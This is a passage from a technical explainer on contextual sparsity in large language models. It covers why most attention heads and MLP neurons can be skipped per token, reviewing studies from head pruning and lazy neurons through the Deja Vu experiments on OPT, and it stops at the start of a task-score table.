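# Contextual sparsity in large language models: why silencing most attention heads and MLP neurons changes the output little

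## What it means to silence part of a transformer

Contextual sparsity means that, at any one token (a word or a fragment of a word), most of a trained language model's attention heads and most of the neurons in its MLP blocks contribute so little that the model would make nearly the same prediction without them. The units that matter change with the text, so a neuron that adds nothing at one token may be essential at the next. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed the hypothesis under this name and reported that about 85% of the parameters of OPT-175B, a large model Meta released in 2022, are dispensable for a given input. Skipping these units can make a model faster, because the computer need not fetch or multiply their weights.

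### Heads and neurons as terms in a sum

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block, which many papers call a feed-forward network (FFN). Each block computes an output from a rescaled copy of the current vector and adds that output to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

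Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each head in the block assigns a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, and takes the weighted average of vectors computed from them. The usual description then stacks the heads' results r₁, r₂, … into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix W, which makes the heads look inseparable. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one slice per head and observed that

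W [r₁; r₂; …] = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …

The output of an attention block is the sum of one vector per head. Silencing a head removes its vector from the sum and leaves the outputs of the other heads in the block unchanged. The outputs of heads in later layers do change, because their input has shifted slightly.

An MLP block has the same structure with many more terms. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it, leaving out a constant, as

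f(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the input vector, kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, vᵢ holds its output weights, and σ is the activation function, a simple function of one number. The product kᵢ · x measures how well the input matches the pattern in kᵢ. σ turns that match into an activation, and the neuron multiplies the fixed vector vᵢ by this activation and adds the result to the block's output. Geva and colleagues had people examine the texts that most strongly activated individual neurons in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. One neuron's top texts all ended in a time range, and another's were about television shows. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer of that design, so most of the possible savings are there.

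### Exact zeros and small values

Whether a neuron can contribute exactly nothing depends on σ. Three functions matter here:

- ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)
- GELU(z) = z Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z
- SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), also known as Swish

ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so a neuron whose kᵢ · x is negative adds exactly zero. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced GELU as a smoother alternative. GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), which is small for negative z but never zero. At z = −1, ReLU gives 0, GELU gives about −0.16 and SiLU gives about −0.27.

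Most recent models have also changed the block around the function. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first of the MLP's two weight matrices with a pair of matrices and multiplied their outputs entry by entry. In the variant called SwiGLU, neuron i contributes

SiLU(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

where gᵢ and uᵢ are its gate weights and its up-projection weights. This gated MLP is still a sum over neurons, but a term vanishes only when one of its two factors happens to be exactly zero, which is rare. Shazeer measured small gains in quality, offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU has since become a standard component of open models, among them Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, as *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) notes. Exact zeros have not disappeared altogether. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses squared ReLU, which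 is zero wherever ReLU is.

In a ReLU model, much of the sparsity can be measured by counting zeros. In a SwiGLU model, researchers have to choose which values are small enough to treat as zero, so the sparsity figure depends on their rule, and each value they zero introduces an error. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps the largest entries of a vector until their absolute values add up to a chosen fraction of the total, and sets the rest to zero. *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) measures the length of each neuron's whole contribution, including its output vector, and silences the neurons that fall below a threshold.

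### The formal definition

Liu and colleagues define contextual sparsity by restricting both sums. Let y be the input to a block at the current token. From all the neurons of an MLP block choose a subset S_M, and from all the heads of an attention block choose a subset S_A. With Hᵢ(y) for the result of head i and Wᵢ for its slice of the output matrix, the sparsified blocks are

MLP(y; S_M) = Σ σ(kᵢ · y) vᵢ, summing only over the neurons i in S_M

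MHA(y; S_A) = Σ Hᵢ(y) Wᵢ, summing only over the heads i in S_A

The aim is to find the S_M and S_A that minimise the error between these sums and the full ones, within a compute budget that limits how many units the sets may contain. The sparsity is called "contextual" because the sets depend on y. A model has contextual sparsity to the extent that small sets give small errors.

This definition requires only that the right sets exist. Finding them without first computing everything is a separate, harder problem. Testing every subset of 4,096 neurons is infeasible, so researchers rank the units by some measure of size and keep the highest-ranked ones. The definition also measures error in only one block. Later layers may shrink or amplify that error, and finding out which requires running the whole model.

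### An example with eight neurons

Consider an MLP block with eight ReLU neurons whose output vectors have just two entries.

| Neuron | kᵢ · x | Activation | vᵢ | Contribution | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | (1, 0) | (3.0, 0) | 3.00 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | (1, −1) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | (1, 1) | (2.0, 2.0) | 2.83 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 0 | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
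| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | (1, 2) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.22 |
| 7 | −2.1 | 0 | (1, −2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0, 2) | (0, 3.0) | 3.00 |

The full output is (5.3, 5.0). If we keep only the neurons in S_M = {1, 4, 8} and silence the other five, a sparsity of 62.5%, the output becomes (5.0, 5.0). The error is (0.3, 0), which has length 0.3. The full output has length 7.29, so the relative error is about 4.1%. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold on real models using the same ratio, which is the length of the silenced neurons' combined contribution divided by the length of the block's full output.

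Neurons 2, 5 and 7 were already at zero, so silencing them doesn't change the output. The whole error comes from neurons 3 and 6. It is smaller than the lengths of their separate contributions (0.28 and 0.22) would suggest, because the second entries of those contributions cancel. If we replace ReLU with GELU and keep everything else the same, no neuron is at zero, and silencing the same five gives a relative error of about 4.9%.

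A neuron's contribution depends on its output vector as much as on its activation. If v₆ were (10, 20), neuron 6 would contribute (1, 2) despite its activation of only 0.1, and dropping it would change the output substantially. This is the reason to rank neurons by their whole contribution rather than by activation alone.

### Pruning, skipping and reading less context

Static pruning removes the same units for every input. Permanently deleting neuron 2 in the example would lose nothing at this token, but at another token k₂ · x might be 4, and the block's output would then lack a contribution of (0, 4). Liu and colleagues confirmed that different inputs need different heads, and they warn that contextual sparsity in attention differs from head pruning because heads unused for one example may be needed for others. Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, make the same distinction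 for neurons and report that input-dependent skipping reduces performance considerably less than pruning weights does.

Skipping a unit reduces memory traffic and arithmetic, but its weights stay in place, so the model takes up as much storage as before. In a product xW, each entry of x multiplies one row of W, so the processor doesn't need to fetch the row when the entry is zero, as *Vortex* (2026) explains. This matters because moving weights out of memory takes up most of the time when a model generates text for one or a few users at once, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Prox*. Experiments that only test whether the prediction changes can instead set a neuron's output to zero after computing it, which has the same effect on the prediction but doesn't save the work of computing that output.

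Mixture-of-experts models build a coarse version of this selection into their design. Their MLP layers consist of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a trained router picks a few for each token. Nemotron 3 Nano, for example, activates 6 of 128 routable experts, alongside two that always run. Contextual sparsity is more surprising in ordinary dense models, which are designed to run every unit for every token.

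Papers on attention also use "sparsity" to describe dropping tokens within a head. A head's result is a weighted sum over the tokens of the context, and context sparsity (or token sparsity) shortens that sum by keeping only the few tokens with the largest weights. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (Joshi, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 models. The largest hybrid model among them, Qwen3.5-27B, stayed within two points of its normal scores on retrieval, mathematics and coding tasks while using about one fiftieth of the context at each step. No head was silenced in that experiment. Silencing a head removes its whole result from the block's sum, and a model that tolerates dropped tokens may not tolerate this.

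### What counts as nearly the same output

Researchers have used at least three standards for "nearly the same output": the same next token, a similar perplexity, and the same benchmark score. Much of the evidence on how these standards relate comes from models compressed in other ways, mainly by quantization (storing weights in fewer bits) and static pruning, but the same measurements apply when units are silenced.

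The strictest of the three is agreement on the next token. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models with the originals. Both were given the same preceding text at every position, and Felicio counted how often the top-ranked token changed. This flip rate was close to the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities (half the sum of their absolute differences), with a median ratio of 1.05. Flips happen where the two leading tokens are almost tied. A changed token need not be a worse one, and Felicio stresses that fidelity to the original model and accuracy on tasks can diverge.

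Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed text, and lower is better. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens that actually come next. A perplexity of 8 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is one eighth. Luo and colleagues use perplexity to set their sparsity figures, silencing neurons until perplexity on a validation text has risen by 1%. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) points out that changes can cancel because perplexity is an average. Suppose a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 before silencing, and 0.25 and 0.2 after. The product is 0.05 both times, so perplexity stays at 4.47 even though the first probability has halved and the second has doubled.

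Benchmark scores can hide changes in the same way. Szatkowski and colleagues define critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original performance, but a model could meet that standard and still answer many individual questions differently. Dutta and colleagues found that quantized models' accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by no more than 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changes in the two directions roughly cancel out because a model's wrong answers tend to be the ones it chose by a narrow margin. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed 13.2% of the original model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones.

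The standards also give different results. When Luo and colleagues let perplexity rise by 10% in small models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, average scores fell by 0.45 points on commonsense reasoning and 3.64 on reading comprehension. One reason is that a multiple-choice score depends only on which option ranks first, while perplexity depends on the probabilities. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found that the correlation between the two measures under compression ranged from 0.20 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ to 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage. In tests on financial tasks, *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found that perplexity ranked compressed models correctly for classification but not for questions that require calculation. One pruning method, Wanda, preserved much of the classification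 performance, but numerical question answering largely collapsed.

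## Prunable heads and quiet neurons, 2019 to 2022

Before 2023, researchers studied surplus attention heads and inactive MLP neurons separately. The head studies used static pruning, which removes the same heads for every input. The neuron studies found that each input activated a different small set of neurons, which led researchers to look for what in training makes activations sparse.

### Removing attention heads

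Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set heads to zero in two trained models without retraining them. One was BERT, a Google language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The other translated English into French, using an encoder to process the English sentence and a decoder to generate the French one. Both parts have self-attention over their own tokens, and the decoder also attends to the encoder's output. Each of these three kinds of attention had 6 layers of 16 heads.

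They first removed one head at a time. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed individually, and in half of those cases the translations improved. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. The full model scored 36.05. They then kept only the best head in one layer at a time. This did little harm in most layers, but in the last layer of decoder-to-encoder attention it lowered BLEU by more than 13 points.

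Removing heads from the whole model at once was much more damaging. To decide the order, Michel and colleagues scored each head h by

I_h = average over inputs x of | A_h(x) · ∂L/∂A_h(x) |

where A_h(x) is the head's output and L is the loss, the error that training minimises. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output went to zero. Taking the absolute value prevents increases on some inputs from cancelling decreases on others. In this order they could remove 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable loss, after which performance fell sharply. A head may be dispensable only because another head does similar work, so the number of heads that can go one at a time is a poor guide to how many can go together. The score is also an average, and a head that matters a great deal for a few inputs can rank low.

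Some heads became redundant during training. After the first two passes through the data, removing heads from a smaller translation model lowered its performance in proportion to the number removed, which suggests that all heads mattered about equally at that stage. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85 to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads by letting the rest adapt. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that was the same for every sentence, and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. They kept the decoder's weights fixed so that it could not compensate for the removed encoder heads. With 10 of its 48 encoder heads, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model on a standard English–Russian benchmark,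 and with 4 heads it stayed within 0.25 BLEU on film and television subtitles.

The heads that survived longest had recognisable functions. Many attended to a neighbouring word or to a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as the subject of a verb, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. As pruning went on, some heads that had tracked position began to track grammar as well. The result therefore shows that 10 heads could be trained to work without the other 38, not that those 38 were idle in the original model.

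Surplus heads also seem to help during training. When Voita and colleagues pruned 144 heads to 58 across all three kinds of attention, BLEU fell from 29.6 to 29.36. A new model trained from the start with the same 58 heads reached only 28.95. A simplified mathematical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests that, with H heads and F hidden features in the data, about H − F heads could be removed without significant loss. This result is for two modified versions of the function that computes attention weights.

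### Grouping neurons that fire together

*MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) chose which MLP units to use based on the input. The paper studied T5, a family of Google encoder-decoder models with ReLU, and counted a neuron as active when its output was positive. In a fine-tuned T5-Large (700 million parameters), 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. The largest model tested, with 3 billion parameters, was even sparser.

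They used this to turn each MLP block into a mixture of experts after training. For every pair of neurons in a block, they multiplied the two activations whenever both were positive and added up the products over the training data. A graph-partitioning algorithm then divided the 4,096 neurons in each T5-Large block into 128 groups of 32, so that pairs with high totals tended to be in the same group. They trained a small router network to predict from the block's input how much activation each group would contain, and the model computes only the groups with the highest predictions. The router is an early example of a sparsity predictor, a function that takes little compute and predicts which units will matter before the model computes them.

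With 20% of the neurons, the converted model scored 87.5% on MNLI, a sentence-inference test, and 79.0% on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, compared with 89.5% and 81.3% for the original model. Zhang and colleagues also tried oracle selection, which computes all the activations first and then picks the best groups. It scored 89.1% and 80.8%, so most of the loss came from the router's wrong guesses. Forming the groups at random lowered the router's scores to 84.1% and 75.0%.

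Using 10 to 30% of the MLP parameters preserved over 95% of the original performance across models and tasks, though RACE, the hardest of the three main tasks, needed more than the others. Using a quarter of the neurons made T5-Large about twice as fast on a CPU but only 1.2 times as fast on a GPU. In T5-Small, the router picked some groups for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%, so the choice of groups varied less than the sparsity figures might suggest.

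### Lazy neurons

Li, You and colleagues (2023) followed the sparsity through training in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, which first appeared in 2022. Their main example was T5-Base, with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers and 3,072 neurons in each MLP block. At initialisation about 50% of the activations were nonzero, because random weights give ReLU positive and negative inputs equally often. By the end of training the average was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per block for each token, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%.

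The figures were almost the same on text outside the training set. BERT models with ReLU had under 10% nonzero activations, and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, averaged 6.3%. ResNets, an older type of image network, had over 10% in every layer.

Larger models activated a smaller percentage of their neurons. Many middle layers of a 32-layer encoder had under 1% nonzero activations, while no layer of the shallower models fell below 1%. Widening the MLP blocks also lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised their number, so a wider model can skip a larger share of its neurons and still have more to compute.

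Li and colleagues found that the first encoder layer of T5-Base uses different neurons for different inputs, rather than relying on the same few. Across 409,600 tokens, a few neurons were active about half of the time, while about 93.5% were active on fewer than 10% of tokens. Even the least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four, so none was dead. Li and colleagues stress that this kind of sparsity doesn't make neurons safe to delete.

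That finding does not hold for every ReLU model. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer decoder with 32,768 neurons per layer. Each token activated between 2.6% and 7.1% of a layer's neurons. Over a batch of 8,192 tokens, 95.6% of the last layer's neurons activated at least once, but only 13.3% of the first layer's did, down from 97.0% at the start of training. The smaller sample can't explain the contrast with T5-Base, because 99% of T5-Base's neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens and would almost certainly fire at least once in a batch of this size. Training settings had some influence: with a third of the learning rate, the first layer used 37.4% of its neurons.

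Wild and Anderson also permanently switched off every neuron that was silent in one batch at step 50,000 of a million-step run. This removed about 30% of the neurons and made no statistical difference to accuracy over the rest of training. Removing the same share at random made performance collapse. Static pruning works for neurons that have gone permanently silent, and this model had many of them.

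### Where the sparsity comes from

Li and colleagues tested three possible causes by changing the data on which they trained a Vision Transformer.

The first possible cause was meaningful labels, which might let the network organise its inputs compactly. To test this, the researchers replaced 50%, 70% or 100% of the image labels with random ones. Activations became sparser as the share of random labels rose to 70%. With fully random labels, the early layers became sparser and the later ones denser, but every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active.

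Natural images also have a simpler structure than their pixel count suggests, and a network might exploit it. Replacing every image with random pixels again left all layers under 10%.

The third hypothesis was that the network had more capacity than it needed to fit a limited training set. To test this, Li and colleagues generated new random images and labels throughout training, so the model never saw the same example twice. Some middle layers had between 10% and 20% nonzero activations, clearly more than before but still far below the initial 50%. The data affects how sparse a network becomes, but none of the three hypotheses accounts for most of the drop. All three tests used an image model, so the evidence for language models is indirect.

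This left the training process itself. Li and colleagues supported that explanation with a calculation for the last MLP block of a network at the start of training. Let pᵢ be the input to the ReLU of neuron i, and vᵢ its output vector. The network's output is

f = Σᵢ ReLU(pᵢ) vᵢ

and the loss is half the squared distance between f and the target y. Consider a neuron j that is active, so that pⱼ > 0. A small increase in pⱼ moves the output in the direction of vⱼ, and the loss changes at the rate

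∂L/∂pⱼ = (f − y) · vⱼ

Substituting the sum for f splits this rate into three parts:

∂L/∂pⱼ = Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(pᵢ) (vᵢ · vⱼ) + pⱼ ‖vⱼ‖² − y · vⱼ

At initialisation the output vectors are random, average zero, and have no systematic relation to one another or to the target, so the first and third parts are zero on average. The second part is always positive, because pⱼ and the squared length are both positive. Raising pⱼ therefore increases the loss on average, and gradient descent, which changes the network to lower the loss, tends to reduce pⱼ. Intuitively, an active neuron's output at first only adds noise to the prediction, so reducing that output reduces the error. Li and colleagues proved the same result for cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models.

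The calculation covers only the last block and the first training step. After one update, the output vectors depend on the targets, and the third part no longer averages to zero. The calculation also shows only that active neurons tend to become less active, not how many will reach zero. In the T5 run, the percentage of nonzero activations kept falling for some time and then levelled off.

### Step sizes and flat minima

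Researchers later proposed theories to cover the rest of training. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, start from the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which arises because each update is computed from a small random sample of the data. With large steps, the weights jump back and forth across a valley of the loss, and the loss levels off well above zero. The noise stays strong throughout this phase because it grows with the loss.

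They conjecture that the noise shrinks the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, except for derivatives needed to fit the data. The derivatives with respect to a ReLU neuron's own weights are zero on every example where the neuron is inactive, so shrinking them favours neurons that are active on few examples.

The mathematical support comes from diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input by two trained numbers and add up the results. For other networks, the effect is a conjecture supported by experiments. In one layer of DenseNets, a type of image classifier, large steps typically left 10 to 20% of the features active, and small steps left 50 to 60%. The measure counts neurons with nearly identical activations as one, so some of the difference may come from duplicated neurons rather than silent ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not test transformers.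 Li and colleagues could not train T5 or ViT effectively with SGD, but on ResNets they found activations at least as sparse with Adam, the kind of optimiser that transformers usually need, as with SGD.

In *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) build on the common view that SGD settles in flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. A small change to an early layer's weights alters the inputs of all later layers, so at a flat minimum the later layers must be robust to small changes in their inputs. Neurons whose activation function is locally flat do not pass these changes on, so having many of them is one way to achieve robustness. With ReLU, these are exactly the inactive neurons.

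Robustness can have sources other than sparsity, and the theory needs further assumptions to exclude them. One assumption is that the nonzero singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, do not differ too widely. The result covers fully connected networks with LayerNorm, a standard rescaling step. For transformers, it requires training with added noise, such as dropout.

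A newer version drops the requirement for special training. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, prove for ReLU blocks that

average number of active neurons = S / g

S is the average total squared gradient of the loss with respect to the block's input weights, and g is the average amount one active neuron contributes to this total. With cross-entropy loss, S also measures how sharply the loss curves, so it is low at a flat minimum. For transformers, S is computed as if every token had its own copy of the weights.

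Dividing the total, S, by the average per active neuron, g, gives the number of active neurons, so the equation holds for both dense and sparse networks. It can explain sparsity only if something makes the ratio fall. Peng and colleagues measured both quantities while training a Vision Transformer and found that S rose, but g rose faster. Measured by S, the loss became more sharply curved as activations became sparser, so it is hard to attribute the sparsity to increasing flatness alone. Late in training on ImageNet, a large image collection, the activations became somewhat denser again.

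Another experiment by Peng and colleagues better supports the idea that flat regions of the activation function matter. They designed activation functions that are flat but nonzero over an interval and trained Vision Transformers with them, using a modified MLP block to strengthen the effect. In most of the deeper blocks, at least 70% of the derivatives became zero, while in most layers at least 70% of the activations were nonzero. Training moved the neurons into the flat region even though their outputs there were nonzero. This suggests that zeros are common in ReLU networks because ReLU happens to be zero where it is flat.

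None of these theories covers gated MLPs, because each treats a neuron's activation as a function of a single weighted sum of the inputs. Part of Li and colleagues' calculation still applies to them, however. If hⱼ is the product of the gate and the up-projection for neuron j, the average gradient at initialisation with respect to hⱼ is hⱼ times the average of ‖vⱼ‖². The first update therefore tends to move hⱼ towards zero, whether hⱼ is positive or negative. That would make small values more common, but it gives no reason to expect exact zeros.

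### Enforcing sparsity with a top-k rule

Li and colleagues also built the Top-k Transformer, which guarantees sparsity by keeping the k largest activations in each MLP block and setting the rest to zero, both during and after training. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters and 16,384 neurons per block lost only about 0.3% in accuracy with k = 128, less than 1% of the neurons.

They then tested whether the rule makes models more reliable, using Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet-1k, a set of 1.3 million labelled images. They replaced some of the training labels with random ones in one test and added noise to the test images in another. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For comparison, they trained a model with an L1 penalty instead of the top-k rule. This penalty adds the sum of all activations to the loss, which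 discourages activity more gently.

| Measure | Ordinary ViT | Top-k ViT, k = 128 | ViT with L1 penalty (weight 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 74.85% | 74.83% | 74.98% |
| Accuracy after training with 40% random labels | 59.44% | 62.13% | not tested |
| Accuracy after training with 80% random labels | 25.35% | 30.80% | not tested |
| Accuracy under Gaussian noise | 39.54% | 42.29% | 42.78% |
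| Accuracy under impulse noise | 37.37% | 40.07% | 41.11% |
| Accuracy under shot noise | 38.56% | 40.68% | 41.48% |
| Calibration error | 8.42% | 7.48% | 6.86% |

The top-k rule improved robustness and calibration with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. The L1 penalty did slightly better on every measure reported for both, so the benefit does not depend on a fixed limit. A penalty weight of 1.0 was too strong, leaving only 1.6% of activations nonzero and reducing clean accuracy to 73.21%. The ordinary model already averaged 5.67% nonzero activations, or about 174 of 3,072 neurons, so a limit of 128 was a fairly small change. These gains come from training under the constraint, so they do not imply that silencing neurons in a finished model would make it more robust.

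The speedup was modest. With k at or below 128, an 11-billion-parameter T5 took about 10% less time to generate each token on one of Google's TPU chips. The top-k rule selects neurons only after the model has multiplied the input by the block's first weight matrix, so it saves work only in the second multiplication. To save work in the first as well, Li and colleagues suggested searching for the vectors kᵢ with the largest products kᵢ · x. Fast approximate algorithms exist for this search, but they left open whether the approximation would hurt the model's performance.

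## The 2023 test that silenced heads and neurons together

In 2023, Liu and colleagues combined the two lines of research by silencing heads and neurons at the same time and choosing which ones to silence based on the input. They tested OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters, all larger than the T5 and BERT models of the earlier studies, and did not retrain them.

### Two passes over each input

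The test runs the model twice on each input. In the first pass, every head and neuron runs as usual, and the researchers record which ones produce outputs with a large norm (the length of the output vector). In the second pass, the model uses only the recorded heads and neurons. If its predictions barely change, a small set of heads and neurons is enough for that input. Because the second pass runs through every layer, the comparison includes how later layers affect errors from earlier ones.

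Liu and colleagues ran the test on several datasets, including OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The two passes gave similar predictions or task performance, although the second left out up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the MLP neurons on average. Each MLP block of OPT-175B has 49,152 neurons, according to FMInference's documentation for the Deja Vu code, so at 95% sparsity the block uses about 2,460 of them for each token.

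Liu and colleagues put the total at around 85%. They also state that OPT-175B has twice as many parameters in its MLP blocks as in its attention blocks, and with that split the two figures give a higher total:

⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 95% = 90%

The published 85% is therefore a conservative figure. Using 10% of the model's parameters instead of 15% would raise the maximum possible speedup from about 7 times to 10 times.

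The MLP result was less surprising than the attention result. ReLU sets many neurons to exactly zero, and Li and colleagues had already measured this in T5. Attention heads have no such function. The weights that a head gives to the tokens add up to one, so they cannot all be zero. The head's output can still be small, and Liu and colleagues found that most heads with small outputs could be dropped.

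This is oracle selection, but it does not guarantee the best possible sets, because later layers can be sensitive to an output with a small norm and barely affected by losing one with a large norm. In *ShadowLLM*, Akhauri, AbouElhamayed and colleagues (2024) compared the norm with a gradient-based score similar to the one Michel and colleagues had used for heads. They trained predictors on each measure and silenced about half of OPT-13B. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 61.2% with the gradient score and 59.3% with the norm. A better ranking might therefore have allowed Liu and colleagues to silence even more.

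Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) independently repeated the attention half of the test in *Polar Sparsity* and got a less favourable result. They kept the heads with the largest output norms in each layer, set the others to zero and measured perplexity on part of WikiText-2. With 30% of the heads kept, perplexity rose by 5% in OPT-66B and by 37.4% in OPT-6.7B, so the effect depends heavily on model size. Even the larger model exceeded the 1% limit that Luo and colleagues use, although only 70% of its heads were silenced, compared with 80% in the original test. One possible reason is that Shrestha and colleagues kept the same share of heads in every layer. FMInference's documentation describes the middle third of the layers as sparser than the first and last thirds, and sets separate limits for them.

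### Random, fixed and context-free sets

Liu and colleagues tested whether any small set of units would work by choosing neurons at random, and the model's performance degraded drastically. They also confirmed that the recorded sets differ from one example to another, so the model was not using one set for every input.

Akhauri and colleagues measured this variation in OPT-1.3B. They ranked its heads by a gradient-based measure of importance for each of 5,000 inputs from seven tasks. The ranks varied considerably between inputs, especially in the early and late layers. In OPT-13B, removing the same half of the model for every input lowered average accuracy from 58.3% to 55.3%, while both of their input-dependent methods scored above the full model. That may be because the predictors had learned from examples of the same seven tasks, which could have led them to select units useful for those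 tasks.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the right set depends only on the current token and not on the text before it. They fed each block the token's original embedding, which contains no information about the surrounding text, recorded which units responded strongly, and then ran the model with only those units. Accuracy fell even at 50% sparsity, so they concluded that the right set depends on context. But deep blocks never receive a raw embedding in normal use, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing context.

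None of these controls measures how much the sets overlap. Liu and colleagues observed that the number of units needed by at least one input in a batch grows more slowly than the batch, and they took this as a sign that some units are needed by many more inputs than others. Slow growth alone is weak evidence for that, because random sets also overlap. If each of 32 inputs needed a random 5% of the neurons, together they would need about 81% of the neurons, not 160%. Shrestha and colleagues provided more direct evidence by counting active heads in OPT-6.7B. Over 100,000 tokens, some heads were among the most active far more often than others.

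Part of the sparsity in the MLP blocks may not depend on the input. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded which OPT neurons activated on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopaedia articles, computer code and court documents. In some layers of OPT-66B, over 70% of the neurons never activated. These neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Many of the other neurons in those layers activated on very few inputs. OPT-66B had 5,351 neurons that each activated almost only for one small group of tokens, typically variants of a single word, such as "title" and "titles".

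Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the silent neurons in OPT's early layers are not dead, because nearly all the neurons in those layers activated for at least one of 10,000 WikiText-2 samples. Sample size cannot explain why Voita and colleagues found otherwise, because they used a larger and more varied set of text, which should have left fewer neurons silent. If Voita and colleagues are right, static pruning could achieve some of the 95% sparsity in the early layers. In the second half of the network, both studies found neurons that activate for some inputs and not others, so sparsity there depends on the input.

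### From oracle sets to predicted ones

To make the model faster, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to predict which units to keep, using activations recorded on 500 texts from C4, a collection of web pages. With these predictors, they had to keep more units than in the two-pass test.

| Part of OPT-175B | Silenced with oracle selection | Silenced with trained predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | up to 80% | about 50% |
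| MLP neurons | up to 95% | 85% |
| Both together | about 85% | about 75% |

The predictor figures for heads and neurons come from separate experiments, each of which silenced only one of the two. Their average, weighted by parameters, is 73%, close to the 75% at which average accuracy began to fall when Liu and colleagues silenced both. Lowering the share of silenced neurons from 95% to 85% triples the number the model has to compute, and the corresponding change for heads multiplies their number by 2.5.

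Liu and colleagues report that the MLP predictors were more than 99% accurate in the early layers and around 93% accurate in the last ones. The predictors for heads were near 99% accurate in the early and late layers and around 93% in the middle. These figures are hard to interpret when most units are inactive. If every neuron counts equally and 95% are inactive, a predictor that marks every neuron as inactive is 95% accurate but finds none of the active ones.

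Another experiment suggests that the gap for MLPs comes partly from the predictors. In OPT-1.3B, Liu and colleagues used a search algorithm called HNSW to find the neurons whose input weights best match the current input, an approach that Li and colleagues had also proposed. At 90% sparsity, perplexity on C4 rose only from 14.2 to 14.4, and accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 41.5% to 43.1%. The search took longer than computing the whole block, so it could not make the model faster. OPT-1.3B is also much smaller than OPT-175B, so the 90% figure may not hold for the larger model.

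### The task scores

Liu and colleagues tested the predictors on seven tasks. The table shows OPT-175B's accuracy in per cent with nothing silenced, with only one kind of unit silenced, and with both kinds silenced.

| Task | Full model | 85% of neurons silenced | 50% of heads silenced | Both, 75% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
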